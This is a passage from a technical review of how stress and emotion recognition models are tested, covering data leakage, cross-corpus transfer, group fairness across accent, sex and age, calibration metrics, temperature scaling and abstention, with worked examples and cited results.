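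A change of device is easier to isolate than a change of people or setting. Participants in the WESAD dataset wore a chest belt and a wristband at the same time. A team can train a model on some participants' chest signals, then test it separately on the other participants' chest and wrist signals. The two tests use the same people, moments and labels, so any difference in performance comes from the device or its place on the body.

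### How overlapping windows leak information

Suppose a wristband pipeline uses 64-second windows that start 32 seconds apart, and the tester randomly puts 80% of them in the training set. A test window then has a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance of having at least one neighbour in training. The two windows share half their signal and nearly always have the same label. At the quarter-second steps used for most WESAD features, neighbouring 60-second windows share 59.75 seconds. The model can then score well by matching a test window to its near-copy, without learning anything about stress.

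Removing overlapping data from the training and test sets isn't enough if the same people appear in both. A model trained on someone's resting data can learn that 85 beats a minute is high for that person, but it wouldn't have that baseline for a new customer.

Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas (2026), in *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring*, measured the effect by testing the same models with three data splits. They used WESAD and SWELL-KW, a dataset recorded from office workers under time pressure or interrupted by e-mails. The table gives the macro-F1 of a random forest, in percent, on three-class problems.

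| Data | New people | Random split | Random split with added near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD, heart-rate variability | 71.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SWELL-KW, heart-rate variability | 53.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SWELL-KW, skin conductance | 37.8 | 96.1 | 96.4 |

In the last row, a model barely better than guessing looks almost perfect. A third corpus, AffectiveROAD, which contains wristband recordings of nine drivers, gives a more extreme example. Every model was near chance on new drivers, with a macro-F1 between 26 and 36, but the tree-based models reached 90 to 98 when near-copies of the same data appeared in both the training and test sets.

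The data preparation also differed, so the split doesn't account for the whole gap. In the new-people test, Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas rescaled each person's features, including the test person's, using that person's recording. This uses no labels, but a product would have to record a new wearer for some time before it could do the same.

A paper's description of its data split isn't always reliable. One model had 99.99% accuracy on WESAD under a split that its developers called subject-independent, but it scored 52.1% when tested with one person held out at a time. A tester should therefore check the code or the list of people in each set.

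Randomly splitting one person's data to test a product that learns each wearer's habits causes the same leakage. The developers of the SWELL-KW features reported 95.2% accuracy for models trained and tested on the same person, against 42.5% for a general model tested on new people. They used ten-fold cross-validation within each person, so overlapping windows may explain much of the difference. It is fairer to train on the wearer's first week and test on the second, with a gap of at least one window between them.

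### A check with shuffled labels

Kwon and colleagues checked their pipeline for leaks by shuffling the stress labels within each person and rerunning everything. A model can't learn stress from random labels, so an AUROC well above 0.5 would have revealed a leak. They got 0.482 on WESAD and 0.481 on Stress-Predict, a laboratory corpus, but 0.298 on the hospital nurses' recordings.

A value so far below 0.5 can arise because people differ in how often they report stress, and it isn't a leak. For example, if three nurses are stressed in 90%, 80% and 40% of their windows, a model that has learned nothing and gives each nurse the average rate of the other two would predict 60%, 65% and 85%, which reverses their true order.

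| Nurse | Stressed windows | Other windows | Score given to every window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.65 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 0.85 |

The nurse with the least stress gets the highest score, and the AUROC over all 30 windows is 0.24. So 0.5 isn't always the right reference when a tester pools people with very different rates of stress. Kwon and colleagues also apply the figure of 0.30 to models trained on other corpora, which is doubtful because the other nurses' rates don't affect those models. Calculating the AUROC separately for each person avoids the problem.

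### Three corpora with the same wristband

Kwon and colleagues used three public corpora, all recorded with the Empatica E4 wristband, so their results say nothing about a change of device.

| Corpus | People | Windows | Stress windows | Source of stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 15 | 1,133 | 287 | Speech and mental arithmetic in front of a panel |
| Stress-Predict | 35 | 2,846 | 952 | Colour-word task and a milder interview |
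| Nurse | 15 | 9,226 | 7,347 | Hospital shifts |

They compared three detectors. The first counts skin-conductance responses in each window and treats more responses as more stress, so it needs no training. The second is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the third is gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Both trained models used eight features that should still work on a different corpus, such as the number and size of skin-conductance responses and the trend in heart rate. They left out average heart rate, skin conductance and temperature because these absolute levels differ between devices.

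The table gives AUROC. The simple count has one value per corpus because it learns nothing from the training data.

| Test corpus | Simple count | Logistic, new people | Boosting, new people | Logistic, new corpus | Boosting, new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.737 |
| Stress-Predict | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.633 | 0.564 | 0.558 |
| Nurse | 0.553 | 0.450 | 0.489 | 0.541 | 0.559 |

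Logistic regression trained on the two weak corpora still scores 0.890 on WESAD, slightly more than when it is trained on other WESAD participants. WESAD is an easy test because its stressor is strong, so a high score there reflects the corpus as much as the model. Reporting only this row could therefore make the detector seem to transfer better than it does.

Boosting is the exception to the good results on WESAD. It does as well as the others on new people but falls to 0.737 when trained on other corpora, significantly below the simple count. Boosting can fit more complicated patterns, and some of those it learned were evidently specific to the other two protocols. On these data, the leave-one-subject-out test alone would have given no reason to prefer the simpler model.

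Resampling whole people gives a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.95 for logistic regression on WESAD, 0.53 to 0.60 on Stress-Predict and 0.42 to 0.66 on the nurses. The last interval includes both chance and modest real ability, so 15 nurses are too few to show which is correct.

### Matching heart rate to separate stress from arousal

Stress raises the heart rate, but so does climbing stairs. A detector could therefore score well by separating an excited body from a resting one. Kwon and colleagues tested for this by comparing stress and non-stress windows at the same heart rate. For each person separately, they

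1. put every window into a bin 5 beats a minute wide, according to its average heart rate;
2. counted the stress and non-stress windows in each bin and took the smaller number;
3. kept that many windows of each kind, chosen at random;
4. combined what was left and tested the detectors on people outside the training set.

For one person, some of the bins might look like this, with invented counts.

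| Heart rate | Stress windows | Other windows | Kept of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–65 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 70–75 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 80–85 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 95–100 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The seven remaining windows of each kind cover the same heart rates, so heart rate can no longer separate them. Kwon and colleagues repeated the random choice seven times. They also tested a version limited to skin conductance and temperature. The detector here uses gradient boosting with the full set of features, so its scores on all windows are higher than in the previous table.

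| Corpus | All windows | Matched windows | Matched, skin signals only | Windows kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.935 | 318 |
| Stress-Predict | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.607 | 1,524 |
| Nurse | 0.621 | 0.544 | 0.548 | 2,210 |

On WESAD, the skin signals alone still identify stress after matching, so a raised heart rate doesn't explain the good result. Kwon and colleagues also compared the matched score with and without the average heart rate, and the difference was close to zero in all three corpora. That result is informative only for WESAD. In the other two corpora, no feature separates stress from calm, so removing one can't make much difference.

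Matching also limits the range of stress reactions the test covers. In WESAD, it kept 159 of the 287 stress windows. The excluded windows probably had the highest heart rates, which the same person rarely reached when calm, so the result applies mainly to milder reactions.

Movement can also differ when heart rates are equal. Kwon and colleagues applied a movement threshold from an unrelated dataset to WESAD. In the 102 windows above that threshold, the AUROC was 0.530 for the simple count and 0.467 for logistic regression. Even the strongest corpus loses its signal when people are physically active, which matters for any wristband worn outside a laboratory.

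### Why movement features transferred badly

One remedy is to add accelerometer data so that the model can distinguish exercise from stress. Kwon and colleagues added four movement features. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression without and with these features, and the AUROC of a single movement measure used alone. For the single measure, a value below 0.5 means less movement under stress.

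| Test corpus | Movement alone | New people | New corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 0.828 | 0.876 → 0.898 | 0.890 → 0.836 |
| Stress-Predict | 0.481 | 0.628 → 0.681 | 0.564 → 0.520 |
| Nurse | 0.590 | 0.450 → 0.468 | 0.541 → 0.519 |

In every corpus, movement features improved results when the test changed only the people and worsened them when it changed the protocol. WESAD participants stood and spoke during the stress task, so movement indicated stress. Stress-Predict participants mostly sat, so movement indicated almost nothing. The model had learned what each experimenter asked people to do. Boosting showed the same pattern except on WESAD, where movement features raised its transfer score slightly, from 0.737 to 0.762.

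The accelerometer can still be useful for detecting bad signals, but it is dangerous to let the model use movement as evidence for or against stress.

### Four adaptation methods

Domain adaptation adjusts a model to a new corpus using that corpus's recordings but not its labels. Kwon and colleagues tried four methods:

- CORAL changes the training features so that their variances and correlations match those of the new corpus.
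- Subspace alignment finds the main directions in which the features vary in each corpus and maps one set onto the other.
- Transfer component analysis computes new features whose distributions are similar in both corpora.
- Importance weighting counts a training window more heavily if it resembles windows from the new corpus.

On Stress-Predict, the four methods scored between 0.564 and 0.567, the same as no adaptation. On the nurses, they scored between 0.542 and 0.574. Subspace alignment scored highest there, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.71. Kwon and colleagues chose the settings for that method and for transfer component analysis by looking at the test score, so both methods would probably have scored lower if the settings had been chosen without it.

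All four methods make the features of two corpora more alike, but none of them tests whether a feature means the same thing in both. If movement accompanies stress in one protocol and calm in another, matching the amounts of movement leaves the model with the wrong rule. Labels from the new corpus could correct that, but when Kwon and colleagues added labelled data from eight nurses to the training set, the AUROC on the remaining nurses rose by only 0.029 (SD 0.024). A lack of labels in training is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. Kwon and colleagues did not try adaptation with deep networks because the corpora have too few people for it.

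### What the nurses' recordings can't settle

With a cut-off of 0.5, logistic regression trained on the other two corpora flagged 58.3% of the nurses' stress windows and 53.5% of their other windows. About 81% of its alarms were correct, which is little better than chance because 80% of all the windows were stress windows. In the hypothetical stress app, where 76 of the 84 decisions each day fall in calm moments, the same false-alarm rate would mean 41 needless offers. Boosting flagged 35.6% of the stress windows and 27.5% of the others.

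These figures rule out using the detectors as an alarm for nurses, but the labels are too weak to show whether the wristband signals lack information about stress. A detection algorithm picked out possible stress events, and the nurses confirmed or rejected them in a survey at the end of the shift. The nurses could also add events, but none did. One label can cover several hours, including many calm minutes.

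A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of windows labelled "stress" that were truly stressful, and u the share among the windows labelled "no stress". If the labelling errors are unrelated to the signals,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (s − u) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If s is 0.3 and u is 0.2, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.54 when tested, almost exactly what logistic regression scored. Nobody knows the real values of s and u, so the detector could be useless, or it could be good and the labels bad.

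Other evidence suggests that problems with labels don't fully explain the weak detection. The detectors were also weak on Stress-Predict, whose labels come from the experiment's time log. Moving those labels by up to 64 seconds in either direction left the AUROC of the simple count between 0.548 and 0.582, so poor timing doesn't explain the weakness. Perhaps the tasks caused too little stress to show up in the skin signal.

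Kwon and colleagues also looked for the source of the nurses' small remaining signal. When they compared only windows with similar amounts of movement, the AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.541 to 0.499, so its slight advantage over chance came from telling busy periods from quiet ones. For the 13 nurses with both kinds of window, individual AUROCs ranged from 0.370 to 0.725, with a median of 0.511. Collecting short ratings during the shift, close to each event, would help the next test distinguish a weak signal from weak labels.

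### A new speech corpus, with and without noise

Speech models also lose accuracy on a new corpus. Tiwari and colleagues tested their arousal classifier, a random forest trained on IEMOCAP, on a German and an English corpus of acted speech. The F1 scores below are in percent, and those for noisy speech are averages over all noise types and levels.

| Test speech | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 77.7 | 52.0 |
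| New corpora | 56.8 | 49.0 |

Noise alone lowers the score by 25.7 points and the new corpora alone lower it by 20.9, but together they lower it by only 28.7. Either change alone leaves the classifier close to chance, so adding the other can't lower the score much further. The combined drop is therefore weak evidence of how the two problems interact, and the joint test becomes useful only once a model passes each test separately.

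Unfamiliar voices may not explain all of the drop in score on the new corpora. These corpora have no arousal ratings, so Tiwari and colleagues counted angry and happy clips as high arousal and sad and neutral ones as low. They also describe an 80/20 split of IEMOCAP, apparently random, without mentioning speakers. If the same ten actors were in both parts, the score of 77.7 is too high and the true loss from changing corpus is smaller than it appears.

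### Tests for accent, language, sex and pitch

An average over new people can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Derington and colleagues tested speech models for differences between groups by comparing each group with all groups combined.

| Test | Recordings | Groups | Emotion labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | People reading the same English paragraph | 31 accents, five women and five men each | No |
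| Language | Volunteers reading sentences | Six languages, 2,000 clips each | No |
| Sex | IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast | Women and men | Yes |
| Pitch | MSP-Podcast | Speakers averaging up to 145 Hz, 145 to 190 Hz, or above 190 Hz | Yes |

If the data has labels, the test compares accuracy, using measures such as unweighted average recall (UAR), the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), precision and recall. Without labels, it can compare only the predictions. If a model labels 30% of Italian clips "angry" but 15% of clips overall, it may be biased, or the Italian volunteers may have read livelier sentences. The accent test rules out the second explanation because everyone reads the same words. The pitch test checks whether a model uses high pitch as a shortcut for detecting excitement. Raised voices usually have a higher pitch, so a model may label anyone with a naturally high voice as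 excited.

Before comparing a model's predictions across groups, testers need to balance groups whose true emotions differ. If the women in a corpus happen to be happier than the men, even a perfect model will give them different predictions. To balance the groups, Derington and colleagues drew 1,000 clips from the smallest one and picked clips with similar labels from the others.

### Setting a threshold with 1,000 random models

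An unbiased model's results will still differ slightly between two groups by chance, and the differences tend to be larger when the groups are small. Suppose a model picks one of four emotions at random. With 60 clips from a group, the share labelled "angry" has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) = 0.056, so a result of 35% instead of the expected 25% would not be surprising. With 1,000 clips, the standard error is 0.014.

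Derington and colleagues used this idea to set their thresholds:

1. Generate random predictions for the same number of groups and clips as in the real test.
2. Find the largest difference between any group and the whole.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Use the largest difference from all the repetitions as the threshold.

Researchers simulated predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 by drawing random values centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of one sixth. With three groups of at least 600 clips each, no group's average differed from the average for all clips by more than 0.025. Chance alone would almost never produce a larger difference in a real model's predictions.

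The method doesn't require anyone to judge how much bias is acceptable, which is both an advantage and a weakness. The accent test assumes 60 clips per group, so its threshold for the share of each emotion is 0.225. The share of clips that a model labels as angry could be 22 percentage points higher for one accent, and the model would still pass. A pass in a small test means only that the test couldn't detect a problem, and Derington and colleagues warn against reading it as proof of fairness.

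The thresholds can also be too strict, because a random model's predictions are independent from clip to clip, while a real model tends to make similar predictions for clips of the same voice. Sixty clips from ten speakers therefore hold less information than sixty independent clips, and one unusual speaker can make a whole accent fail. To correct for this, a team can take its real model's predictions, randomly reassign speakers to groups while keeping each speaker's clips together, recalculate the largest difference, and repeat this 1,000 times. The resulting threshold accounts for the normal variation between speakers.

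All eleven models passed at least 88% of the fairness tests for every type of prediction, a much higher share than for the robustness tests. The model axlstm passed the most, at 98%, but was among the least accurate. A model that hardly responds to emotion is unlikely to respond differently to different groups, so fairness results need to be read alongside accuracy.

### Models that follow the words

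Derington and colleagues' synthetic sentences, spoken in a neutral tone, also show how much each model relies on wording. The shifts below are changes in predicted valence on a scale from 0 to 1. The CCC for valence is an average over real test recordings.

| Model | CCC for valence | Shift with negative words | Shift with positive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| wavlm | 0.51 | −0.12 | +0.13 |
| w2v2-L-robust | 0.50 | −0.12 | +0.13 |
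| hubert-L | 0.49 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| data2vec | 0.47 | −0.15 | +0.16 |
| hubert-b | 0.40 | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| w2v2-b | 0.37 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| w2v2-L-vox | 0.36 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| w2v2-L | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| w2v2-L-xls-r | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN14 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| axlstm | 0.14 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The four models that predict valence best are also the four that respond most to the words, so much of their advantage probably comes from using the meaning of the English words. This is reasonable in itself, since the raters who supplied the labels heard the words too. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that models using only the words can match or beat acoustic models.

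Relying on wording becomes a problem when the language changes. All these models learned to recognise emotion from English podcasts, and a model that recognises "terrible" may not recognise the German equivalent, "furchtbar". Its valence score would then depend on tone alone, and it may judge tone no better than a model it easily beat in English. Pretraining on many languages doesn't clearly help. The three models whose pretraining included multilingual speech (w2v2-L-vox, w2v2-L-xls-r and axlstm) hardly respond to English wording, but neither does w2v2-L, which was pretrained only on English.

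Derington and colleagues translated their sentences and repeated the test in eight languages. They compared the shift in each language with the average over all eight and allowed a difference of up to 0.025. Suppose positive words raise valence by 0.12 in English and by 0.02 in each of the other languages. The average is 0.0325, so English differs by 0.0875 and fails. The other languages differ by 0.0125 and pass, even though the model works worse for their speakers. A team should look at the shifts themselves and choose its model by testing on labelled speech in its users' language.

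### Age, ethnicity and culture

A model's performance and fairness on one population may not carry over to another. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) trained models on American English podcasts and tested them for differences between men and women, both on those podcasts and on Taiwanese Mandarin ones. One measure was the difference between the sexes in how often a model detects an emotion, with 0 meaning no difference. The table shows this difference, averaged over four emotions for one model, before and after they reweighted the English training data to reduce bias.

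| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| After reweighting | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The correction partly carries over to Mandarin, where the gap falls by a third in Upadhyay and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that it doesn't carry over. The remaining Mandarin gap is as large as the English gap was before correction, so a team that checked fairness in English would be badly misled about Taiwan. Training the model to hide the speaker's sex in both corpora reduced the Mandarin gap further, to between 0.21 and 0.26. This method requires the sex of the Mandarin speakers during training, but not in use.

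It is less certain whether recognition is worse for women or for men, because the reweighted model appears in two of the paper's tables with different results. For anger in Mandarin, it scores 8 points higher on women than on men in one table and 8 points lower in the other.

Small numbers of speakers are a bigger problem in *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026), a test of an audio language model on five English corpora. The model assigned each emotion to men and women about equally often, with differences of 2 to 10 points, but its accuracy differed much more between the sexes.

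| Corpus | Speakers | Gap in accuracy between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91 | 10.2 points |
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 14.5 points |
| MELD | 6 | 19.3 points |
| EmoV-DB | 4 | 37.0 points |
| RAVDESS | 24 | 46.6 points |

On CREMA-D, the average accuracy gap was 15.6 points between age groups and 8.2 points between ethnic groups, even with equal shares of each emotion.

D'Asaro and colleagues set no threshold for how large a gap could arise by chance, and their measure ignores the sign of a difference, so random gaps never cancel out. If accuracy varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean accuracies of three men and three women will differ by 6.5 points on average even when sex has no effect. With 48 speakers of one sex and 43 of the other, as in CREMA-D, the average difference is 1.7 points. The gaps on CREMA-D are therefore the most credible. Those on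 MELD compare three characters from a television series with three others, and may reflect the model's poor accuracy on a single actor.

*Bridging the gap in FER* (Buades-Rubio, 2025) found that facial expression recognition differed with age, especially for older people's neutral, sad and angry expressions. Three changes reduced the difference, including giving more weight in training to errors on some age groups, and approximate age labels were enough. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between teenagers and adults over 55 who acted emotions in Danish and English. But with only 12 people in each group, a difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations to be detected four times out of five, so the result does not rule out a large age bias.

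Many teams can't run group tests at all, because most datasets of facial expressions have no explicit information on age, sex or ethnicity, as *Biased Heritage* (2025) notes. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use a measure that doesn't need it, the Gini coefficient of the scores for individual speakers. It is the average difference between two speakers divided by twice the mean score:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2 × n² × mean)

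For five speakers with UARs of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the absolute differences over all ordered pairs sum to 4.0, so the Gini coefficient G is 4.0 / (2 × 25 × 0.6) = 0.13. A value of 0 would mean that all speakers have the same UAR. The coefficient measures how unequal the UARs are but doesn't identify which speakers have the lowest ones, and chance variation raises it when each speaker has only a few clips.

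### Does noise widen the gaps?

Noise might reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others, for example if it hides the frequencies that matter most in their voices. The closest evidence comes from speaker recognition rather than emotion recognition. *InterBias-SV* (2026) tested twelve models that check whether two recordings come from the same speaker. In clean speech, the average gap in error rate between men and women was 0.0086. The gap was larger in all nine noisy conditions, ranging from 0.0122 to 0.0493, but it didn't rise steadily as the noise got louder.

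The smaller number of trials in noise could explain much of the increase in the gap between groups. Each group had 5,000 trials in clean speech and only 555 in noise, which makes the random part of a gap about three times as large. The average gap in noise was 0.022, 2.6 times the gap in clean speech, so the smaller sample alone could have produced the increase if most of the clean gap was due to chance.

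Differences between groups also depend on the type of error. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) degraded synthetic faces and measured how well a system identified them. As the images got worse, the rate of wrong matches became more similar across groups, but the rate of missed matches became less similar, with more misses for women and for Black and Asian people. An emotion detector could behave the same way, with false alarms evening out across groups while missed distress becomes more unequal.

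A team can test whether noise affects some groups more than others by comparing each group's drop in performance, using the same people and the same number of clips in clean and noisy conditions. Suppose recall falls from 0.70 to 0.62 for women and from 0.70 to 0.55 for men, an extra loss of 0.07 for men. If individual losses vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, then with 15 people in each group the standard error of that difference is 0.10 × √(2/15) = 0.037, and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.14. With 60 people in each group, it runs from 0.03 to 0.11. The noise should not be so loud that the model fails for everyone, because the gap between groups then disappears.

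## Testing whether confidence falls when accuracy does

Most affect-recognition models output a probability for each emotion, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. Suppose a noisy room causes the stress app to classify a calm wearer as stressed. If the confidence is 0.55, the app can hold back its offer of a breathing exercise, but at 0.97 it has no reason to hold back and interrupts someone who was fine. A model that makes many errors in noise may therefore still be usable if its confidence falls with its accuracy.

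### Two scores for confidence

A calibrated model is right on 80% of the clips to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. The tester sorts the clips into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the clips:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of clips in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

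These are invented results for the same 1,000 clips with and without added noise.

| Mean confidence | Clean clips | Right, clean | Noisy clips | Right, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 50% | 300 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 66% | 300 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 86% | 400 | 65% |

On clean clips, the ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.03. On noisy clips, it is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19. The noise lowers accuracy from 73% to 53%, but average confidence falls only from 76% to 72%.

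With few clips, even a perfectly calibrated model gets a high ECE, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. For a bin with a confidence of 0.7, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.12 with ten clips and 0.04 with a hundred. The clean and noisy tests should therefore use the same number of clips and the same bins.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, either. Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas reduced a gradient-boosting model's ECE to between 0.05 and 0.07 on AffectiveROAD, even though no model recognised drivers' stress better than chance on that dataset. A model can achieve a low ECE by giving every window a confidence close to its overall accuracy.

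The Brier score penalises that trick. For each clip, the tester adds up the squared errors of all the probabilities, then averages over clips:

Brier score = average of [sum over emotions of (probability − outcome)²]

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model gives each emotion and the outcome, which is 1 for the labelled emotion and 0 for the others. Suppose a clip is labelled neutral. A model that outputs 0.40 for anger, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for sadness scores 0.65. A model that outputs 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for the same emotions scores 1.90, close to the maximum of 2, although both models predict anger. Some papers on two-class problems count only one of the classes, which halves the score.

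The Brier score rises when accuracy falls, even if calibration stays perfect, so a stress test needs both a Brier score and a separate measure of calibration for each condition. *Modality-Aware Contrastive and Uncertainty-Regularized Emotion Recognition* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.159 on IEMOCAP for a model with missing inputs, but this is an average, so it can't show whether confidence drops when the text is missing.

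### FER-C and its softened labels

In *FER-C*, Neo and Chen (2023) tested calibration on corrupted face images from AffectNet, RAF-DB and the video dataset AffWild. They applied 17 types of corruption at five severities, producing 85 versions of each image. Their corrupted version of RAF-DB has the same name as the RAF-DB-C that MIVIA describes, but it is a different dataset.

They argue that a badly damaged face shouldn't keep a label of 100% "happy", so they soften the label according to how much of the picture remains visible. Visibility, v, is 1 minus the pixel difference from the clean image, scaled so that the worst corruption has a visibility of 0. With K emotions,

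α = (1 − 1/K) × (1 − v)²

new label = (1 − α) × old label + α/K

With seven emotions and a visibility of 0.5, α is 0.21, so a label of 100% "happy" becomes 82% "happy" and 3% for each of the other six. For AffectNet and AffWild, the label also includes some weight on emotions with similar valence and arousal.

This avoids re-rating thousands of images, but pixel difference is a crude measure of what people can see. Lowering the contrast counts as severe because it changes nearly every pixel, even though the smile may still be obvious, while glass blur counts as mild despite removing fine detail. As a check, five experts each labelled 30 images from every dataset, along with their damaged versions. The experts' labels were generally closer to the softened labels than to the original ones.

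The table gives RAF-DB results in percent, with the score on clean images before each arrow and the score on damaged images after it. "Calibration training" uses one loss that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with high confidence, and another that limits the gap between the model's highest output and the rest.

| Model | F1, ordinary training | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, calibration training |
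|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.6 → 55.2 | 9.9 → 23.2 | 7.5 → 11.1 |
| SCN | 73.4 → 58.3 | 11.7 → 25.0 | 4.7 → 13.3 |
| DMUE | 76.5 → 71.7 | 13.3 → 25.5 | 5.6 → 17.3 |
| RUL | 75.6 → 71.4 | 6.2 → 18.2 | 4.8 → 13.2 |
| SwinV2 | 74.6 → 70.2 | 13.8 → 24.2 | 4.4 → 14.6 |

Calibration error rises sharply on damaged images for every model, and calibration training reduces it with little change in F1. But Neo and Chen scored the clean images against single-emotion labels and the damaged ones against softened labels, and this change of labels can raise the error even if a model's predictions stay the same. For example, a model that gives "happy" a probability of 0.95 on both versions of a face is 0.05 away from a clean-image label of 1.00 but 0.13 away from a softened label of 0.82.

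The results for DMUE suggest that this effect is large. Its F1 fell by only 4.8 points, against 17.4 for the baseline, yet its calibration error rose by almost as much as the baseline's. Softer labels also favour any method that lowers confidence on all images. On AffectNet, calibration training reduced SwinV2's ECE on damaged images from 11.3 to 7.5 but raised it on clean ones from 3.6 to 9.9. Scoring both sets of images against both kinds of label would separate the effect of the damage from that of the labels.

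A newer experiment, in Inoshita and Ueno's *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), avoids the change of label by using FERPlus, a version of the FER-2013 faces with ten raters' votes per image. At the highest severity, a single network's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 60.8% and its ECE rose to 0.269. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was still about 88%.

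### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides the model's raw outputs by a number, T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

probability of emotion k = exp(z_k / T) / [sum over all emotions j of exp(z_j / T)]

Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. The answer stays the same but the confidence drops. Developers choose the T that gives the best calibration on held-out data, which assumes that the model will be overconfident by the same amount in use.

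New wearers are enough to make this assumption fail. Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas fitted temperatures for gradient-boosting stress detectors on people in the training data and, separately, on people outside it. They tested both versions on new people. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Data | Fitted on people from training | Fitted on other people |
|---|---|---|
| WESAD, heart-rate variability | 15.8 | 4.1 |
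| WESAD, skin conductance | 16.6 | 9.2 |
| SWELL-KW, heart-rate variability | 25.6 | 5.4 |
| SWELL-KW, skin conductance | 39.1 | 6.6 |

The model was nearly always right about people it had trained on, so there was no reason for the first method to lower its confidence. In 36 of 60 runs, this method gave the lowest temperature allowed, 0.05, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Fitting on other people never gave a temperature below 2.81. With the usual calibration on shared people, the cut-off for catching 90% of stress on SWELL-KW was almost zero, and the detector raised false alarms in 82% to 100% of the other windows.

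Damaged signals also break the assumption. On the most damaged faces, temperature scaling lowered Inoshita and Ueno's ECE from 0.269 to 0.151, which is still high. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025), which covers general machine learning, found that calibrators fitted on familiar data can worsen a model's uncertainty estimates on shifted data. A team should therefore fit the temperature once, on people outside both the training and test groups, and report the ECE with and without scaling for every condition in the plan.

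### Declining to answer

Abstention means giving no prediction when the confidence is below a threshold. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered cases (the selective risk) against the share of cases answered (the coverage) as the threshold rises from 0 to 1. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, and by the selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The risk at a given coverage is easier to use because a product runs at one point on the curve.

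The thousand clips from the first table give these points.

| Threshold | Clean: answered | Clean: wrong | Noisy: answered | Noisy: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27% | 100% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 22% | 70% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 14% | 40% | 35% |

Suppose the team can accept an error rate of 15%. On clean data, it would choose a confidence threshold of 0.8. In noise, the model still answers 40% of the clips at that threshold and gets 35% of those wrong. The threshold fails because it relies on the model's confidence, and a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a different accuracy in noise than on clean data.

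A team can also derive the threshold from the penalties it assigns to wrong answers and to abstaining. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces this rule to Chow's work in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.8. In the example, clips with a confidence of 0.9 are above this threshold, and on clean data 86% of the answers are right. In noise only 65% are right, so the model should abstain, but it still answers because its stated confidence is still 0.9.

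The threshold needs a margin even without noise. The 14% error on clean clips comes from 500 answers, so its 95% interval runs from 11% to 17%, and wider if the clips come from only a few people. The upper end misses the limit of 15%. The test then goes like this:

1. Choose the threshold on undamaged recordings of people outside the training and test groups, so that the upper end of the interval meets the limit.
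2. Fix the threshold, and run every condition in the plan.
3. Record the coverage and the error among answered cases, for each condition and each group of people.
4. Draw the whole curve for any condition that fails, to see whether a higher threshold would have met the limit.

If no threshold meets the limit, the team needs a better model or a way to recognise the condition.

### Who gets no answer

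Abstention can raise average accuracy by excluding the people for whom the model works badly. In an invented example, a fifth of the clips come from speakers whose accent is rare in the training data.

| Speakers | Clips | Wrong, no abstention | Answered | Wrong, answered clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common accents | 800 | 120 (15%) | 750 (94%) | 65 (9%) |
| Rare accent | 200 | 80 (40%) | 50 (25%) | 15 (30%) |
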